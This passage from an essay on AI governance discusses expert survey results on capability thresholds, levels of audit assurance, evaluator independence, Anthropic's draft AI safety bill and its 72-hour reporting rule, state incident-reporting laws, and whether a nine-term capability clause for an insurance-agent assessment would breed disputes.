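For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 to 2. The experts agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and least that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They agreed less among themselves about who should do the verifying. Those from private companies were less supportive than the others of making developers notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 compared with 1.33).

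How much an assessor can verify depends on time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks and relies on model access and a little private information. The next level takes at least several months and adds extensive internal documents, some continuous monitoring, and staff interviews. The 90-day insurance trial would need something close to the second level, because an assessor with access only to the model could rerun tests but couldn't see who had corrected the agent's work.

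The assessor also needs to be independent. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and says they should not depend entirely on business from Anthropic and similar firms. It also asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a risk report, which is enough time to check an argument but not to repeat months of observation.

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition rules out bribes, but an evaluator who hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.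 A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator and charging the developer for the assessment.

The draft also contains a sort of risk threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This threshold gives a number for the harm but describes its probability only as "imminent". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

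Under the same draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Read literally, this would allow a risk found on day 10 of a 90-day assessment to go unreported until day 93. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator finds the risk.

Incident reports can fill some of the gaps between assessments. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under an "either" rule, one confirmed break-in by a model could count as observed performance, even if no one has yet measured a success rate.

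Mandatory outside testing has made less progress. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The prospects look worse in Congress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

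### Would nine terms mean nine disputes?

One objection is that a complicated rule gives people more to argue about. If each of the nine terms in the insurance example had an independent 5% chance of causing a dispute, the chance of at least one dispute would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). A single test with a single pass mark would avoid most of these disputes.

Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that its policy had defined the interval ambiguously. In April 2026 it had to explain that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Both disagreements were about the company's own document and arose outside litigation.

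But if the clause doesn't specify whether a corrected claim counts as a success, the parties will still argue about it, and they will do so after they know the score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends agreeing on capability thresholds for safety tests at the design stage rather than debating them during the evaluation. Anthropic could fix its ambiguities by rewriting a few sentences, but the parties to a contract can do that easily only before they know who would benefit.

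Many disputes also wouldn't change the result. If the insurance agent had completed 120 claims, it would still be clearly below the pass mark even if the two sides disagreed about 20 of the failures. Disputes matter mostly when the result is between 148 and 169, and for those cases the clause can make the assessor's decision final and set a deadline for it. The parties could also try the clause on an older agent before signing, which would take a few months but show them which terms they read differently.
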